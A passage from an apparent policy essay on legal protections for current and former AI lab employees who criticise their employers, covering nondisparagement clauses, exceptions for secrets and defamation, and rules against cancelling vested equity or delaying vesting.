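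The DeepMind clause shows why this protection is not enough. Kirsch wrote that it contained no exception for protected disclosures, and one of his former colleagues told the Washington Post that even an unenforceable clause could intimidate people. Lawmakers could follow California's approach to noncompetes and require labs to tell current and former staff in writing what they are free to say. They could also ban lifelong promises not to criticise an employer, whatever the subject.

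A former employee could abuse this freedom by revealing how to build something dangerous, or by spreading false stories about an old employer on behalf of a new one. The law can deal with both without silencing honest critics. Secrecy agreements could still cover technical details, with an exception for reports to regulators, and anyone who knowingly lied could still be sued for defamation. The harder cases involve facts that are secret but important, such as the results of an unpublished safety test. A company would call them confidential, while a former researcher might think the public had a right to know.

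Finally, a law could stop labs from cancelling vested equity because of what a former employee says or where they go to work. It would also need to stop labs from shutting critics out of tender offers. A ban without exceptions would protect people who stole code or model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. An exception for theft would be reasonable only if a court decided whether the theft had happened. If a company could judge its own accusations, such as the disputed ones OpenAI made against the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026, it could take a critic's shares with little proof.

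Labs could also get around the ban by paying staff later. If a lab replaced shares that vest every month with a single award that vests after four years, someone who quit after three would get none of it, even though the lab had cancelled no vested equity. A law could require awards to vest at least every quarter. Researchers could also negotiate for this themselves, though the most sought-after ones are most likely to get it.
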